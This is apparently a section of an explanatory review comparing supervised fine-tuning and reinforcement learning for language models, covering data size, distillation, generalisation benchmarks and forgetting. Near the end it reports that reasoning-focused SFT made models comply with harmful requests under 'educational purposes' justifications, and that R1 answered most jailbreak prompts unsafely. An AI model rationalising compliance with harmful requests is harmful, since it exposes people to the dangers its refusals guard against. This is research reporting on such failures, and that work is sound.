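In early 2025, two teams argued that about 1,000 such examples were enough. The s1 team used 1,000 problems with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and the LIMO team used 817 examples. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and reported AIME scores of about 57%. Those scores are higher than DeepSeek got from reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, but well below the 72.6% DeepSeek got from fine-tuning on 800,000 examples.

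Neither result isolates the effect of SFT, because Qwen's developers had already tuned the starting model with both SFT and reinforcement learning. The s1 score also depended on making the model continue reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so with one attempt at each, the 95% interval around a score of 57% runs from about 39% to 73%.

Later work supports the idea that a small set can go a long way. Ren and colleagues compared three ways of spending 640 training steps on Qwen3-14B-Base:

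- one pass through 20,000 examples gave an AIME score of 48.0%;
- eight passes through 2,500 examples, with the same amount of computation, gave 61.7%;
- eight passes through 20,000 examples, with batches eight times as large, gave 66.0%.

When compute was fixed, repeating examples helped more than adding new ones, perhaps because long reasoning is hard to learn from a single pass. A larger set still did best when there was enough compute to repeat it.

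### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, a remedy for the compounding errors of ordinary SFT, uses the teacher's probability for each token that the student writes. Training lowers

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. This is the reverse KL divergence from the example of the two roads, with the teacher as the target.

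Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 = 54". If both models gave the tokens before "54" about the same probability, those tokens add almost nothing to the sum. If the student gave "54" a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.001, that token adds $\log 200$, or 5.3. The student therefore gets a correction at the token where it went wrong. A program that checks the final answer returns only one number for the whole response, so the student needs repeated trials to find which step caused the failure.

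The method needs more access to the teacher model than SFT does. A developer who can only buy finished answers from a company's assistant cannot get the probabilities it assigns to text it did not generate. Alpaca and Vicuna therefore could not have been trained this way with OpenAI's models as teachers, but a company that owns the teacher, or has downloaded an open one, can use the method.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a variant by Shenfeld and colleagues in which a model teaches itself. One copy of the model writes responses without seeing a demonstration. A second copy has the demonstration in its prompt, and its probabilities are used to supervise the first copy's responses. The method uses no explicit reward, yet it reduces forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before tuning. So a developer can get some of the benefits of practice from the same demonstrations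 SFT uses.

### RLHF on unfamiliar inputs

The debate on generalisation includes little work on RLHF itself. The main study is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023). They tuned LLaMA 7B by SFT and by RLHF on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. They then tested the models on different kinds of input, for example by giving news articles to the models trained to summarise Reddit posts. RLHF generalised better than SFT, especially when the new inputs differed greatly from the training data, but its outputs were much less varied.

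This agrees with the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), which reports that RLHF models handle new prompts well and concentrate their probability on a few likely answers. As in the InstructGPT experiments, though, the extra information in the preference data may explain some of the RLHF models' lead. *RLHF Deciphered* also notes that nobody had comprehensively compared how the two kinds of model change with size, so a result at 7 billion parameters may not hold for much larger models.

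### A card game and a walk through a city

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from a 2025 paper of the same name by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks with verifiable rewards. In General Points, the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model follows instructions to navigate a city. It learned to answer with compass directions, and the test required "left" and "right". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

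Chu and colleagues also changed the visual input between training and testing. They trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on New York streets and tested it in other cities. In every case they first gave the model some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each.

| Test | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
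|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New direction words, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised all six scores, while SFT lowered them all. When the rules changed, most of the difference came from SFT's losses. With new card values in the text version, for example, SFT lost 8.1 points and reinforcement learning gained 3.5. When the images changed, reinforcement learning gained far more, so its advantage in those tests came from more than avoiding SFT's losses.

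The experiments do not support skipping SFT. When Chu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the card game without SFT first, every attempt failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses that the checker could not parse. Reinforcement learning also failed to restore performance under new rules when it started from a model with too much SFT.

Part of the gain depended on feedback during the task, as the checker flagged wrong answers and the model could try again. Reinforcement learning improved the score under new card values by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one.

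### Varied instructions and worked reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) accept these results but explain them differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on General Points and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The Sokoban training prompts named the commands up, down, left and right, while the test prompts named others, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

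With ordinary SFT, success on the renamed commands fell to zero. To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a version of the game in which the prompt specified numbers but only the original words worked. Qwen succeeded in 93% of these games. It could still play Sokoban but ignored the instructions, presumably because they had been the same in every training example and it could do well without using them.

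To address this, Lin and colleagues varied the instructions by replacing the four commands with random words in each training example and explaining the new words in the prompt. They also made a set of examples with written reasoning in the answers. The table shows Qwen's success rates in Sokoban.

| Training | Original commands | Numbers as commands | Random symbols | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
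|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 35% | 19% |
| SFT, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 84% | 33% | 9% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 80% | 22% | 57% | 28% |
| SFT, varied commands and reasoning | 100% | 98% | 100% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 55% | 36% | 10% |

Varied commands fixed the failure to follow new instructions, and reasoning helped with harder puzzles. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning in every column. The results on General Points were similar, except that with five cards instead of four, Llama scored 37% with reinforcement learning and 23% with the combination.

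This is convincing evidence that SFT does not have to memorise. It is weaker evidence that SFT generalises as well as reinforcement learning, for three reasons. The team does not identify any of the reinforcement learning runs in the comparison as trained on varied commands. Those runs may also have been poor, since Llama solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles even with the original commands. And the reasoning in the SFT data came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same two tasks, so SFT passed on a skill that reinforcement learning had developed, as it did with R1's students.

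### Giving SFT as many solutions

Reinforcement learning usually produces many solutions to each problem, while an SFT dataset often has one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the gap in generalisation this explains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those twelve from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem matched or beat reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks.

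Hou and colleagues then gave SFT more training data. Reinforcement learning had produced about 39,000 correct solutions, and SFT on the same number of correct solutions came close to matching its performance on the twelve tasks. When they added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to match reinforcement learning's total, SFT performed equally well. This is surprising because the model was learning to copy wrong solutions. They suggest that many of these solutions contain sound intermediate steps.

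Removing problems helped too. SFT generalised better when the set left out every problem that the model had failed to solve during reinforcement learning. The algorithm that Hou and colleagues used, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), offers a possible explanation. It scores each solution against the other solutions to the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

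If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore skips problems that are far too hard, whereas SFT makes the model fit a solution to them.

The source of the solutions also mattered. Among the small sets, solutions from the model already trained with reinforcement learning worked better on the twelve tasks than solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B. The best large set took 90% of its solutions from that model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and SFT on it generalised better than reinforcement learning. Getting that data still required running reinforcement learning first, so the finding is useful to a developer who wants to move a skill from one model to another, but it does not make reinforcement learning unnecessary.

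The average over the twelve tasks may also be misleading. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, while random guessing would get about 10%. The scoring program probably failed to find an answer in most of the model's outputs. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, so some of its lead on unfamiliar tasks may come from giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

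Ren and colleagues trained the same base model with SFT and with GRPO, using the same problems and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, with mixed results elsewhere. They warn against reading this as a general advantage for SFT, because the two methods did not use equal computation and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. The SFT model was also trained on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

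### What tuning makes a model forget

Several studies have found that SFT makes models forget more than reinforcement learning does. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of responses the model already writes, while SFT can move it towards text it would rarely have written. According to Lin and colleagues, earlier studies found that models stay closer to their starting point under reinforcement learning. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning on R1's students had almost no effect on how well they followed instructions. However, those students had already been through SFT, so any damage from it came earlier.

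The result also depends on how long the model has trained when it is tested. Ren and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base became worse at following instructions after one pass through the mathematics examples. After eight passes it had recovered, scoring 68.9% on IFEval, compared with 64.2% before training. InternLM2.5-20B did not recover, falling from 51.1% to 46.9%. Studies that stop after one pass will therefore overstate forgetting for some models.

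The design of some comparisons also determines their result. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* examines an argument that the forward KL divergence, which SFT minimises, causes more forgetting than the reverse. In that argument, the forward objective's target contained only new behaviour, while the reverse objective's target mixed new and old, so the model trained on the reverse objective would naturally keep more of its old behaviour. The same paper cites evidence that SFT causes less forgetting when its data are close to what the model would have written itself.

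Too much SFT can also narrow a model's outputs, a fault people more often associate with RLHF. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares models at different points in SFT on mathematics. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and it falls towards zero as probability concentrates on a single token.

| Amount of SFT | Entropy | Solved on one attempt | Solved within several attempts |
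|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Too much | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

The extra training slightly improved results when the model had one attempt but worsened them when it had several, because its attempts had become too similar. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to choose among, which may explain why Chu and colleagues could not use it to fix their over-trained model.

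Imitating reasoning can also weaken refusals. Ren and colleagues tested their models on harmful requests before and after SFT on mathematics with working. All three base models became much more likely to comply, even though the training examples contained nothing harmful. After training, the models often gave reasons for helping, such as that the request was for educational purposes. Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the explanations alone and 6.3% before training.

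Reinforcement learning does not reliably prevent this. R1's final training stage rewarded safe answers, but R1 still gave unsafe responses to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant built on the same base model, gave unsafe responses to 36.4%. Both models were tested without DeepSeek's separate filter.

### Data or objective

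Some of the disagreement comes from the data. Lin and colleagues fixed the failure on renamed commands without changing the SFT loss, and Hou and colleagues closed most of their gap by adding solutions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) similarly filters the SFT data to narrow the gap in models that process images. Chu and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence about SFT on uniform prompts with little written reasoning, which is a common way to do SFT but not the only one.

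Changing the training objective can also improve results with the same demonstrations. DFT, a method described by Jiang and colleagues, multiplies each token's loss in SFT by the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.01 then gets a hundredth of the usual correction, so a few unlikely tokens no longer dominate training. Its developers report better generalisation. *InfoSFT* (2026), which also reweights tokens, reports gains in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with less forgetting for the amount learned.

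It is harder to tell how much of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from practice and how much from learning which answers are wrong. An experiment could separate them by training four copies of a base model on the same varied prompts:

| | Learns from good answers only | Learns from good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected once, before training | SFT | DPO, or a similar method |
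| Fresh answers from the model as it trains | expert iteration | reinforcement learning |

The answers collected before training would have to come from the base model, after just enough SFT to make it answer. Otherwise the SFT copy could gain skills that another model learned through reinforcement learning, as it did in Lin and colleagues' experiment. If the copies with fresh answers generalised better, the cause would be practice, and if the copies with bad answers did, it would be learning from mistakes. To apply the result to RLHF, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with human comparisons instead of a program that checks answers.
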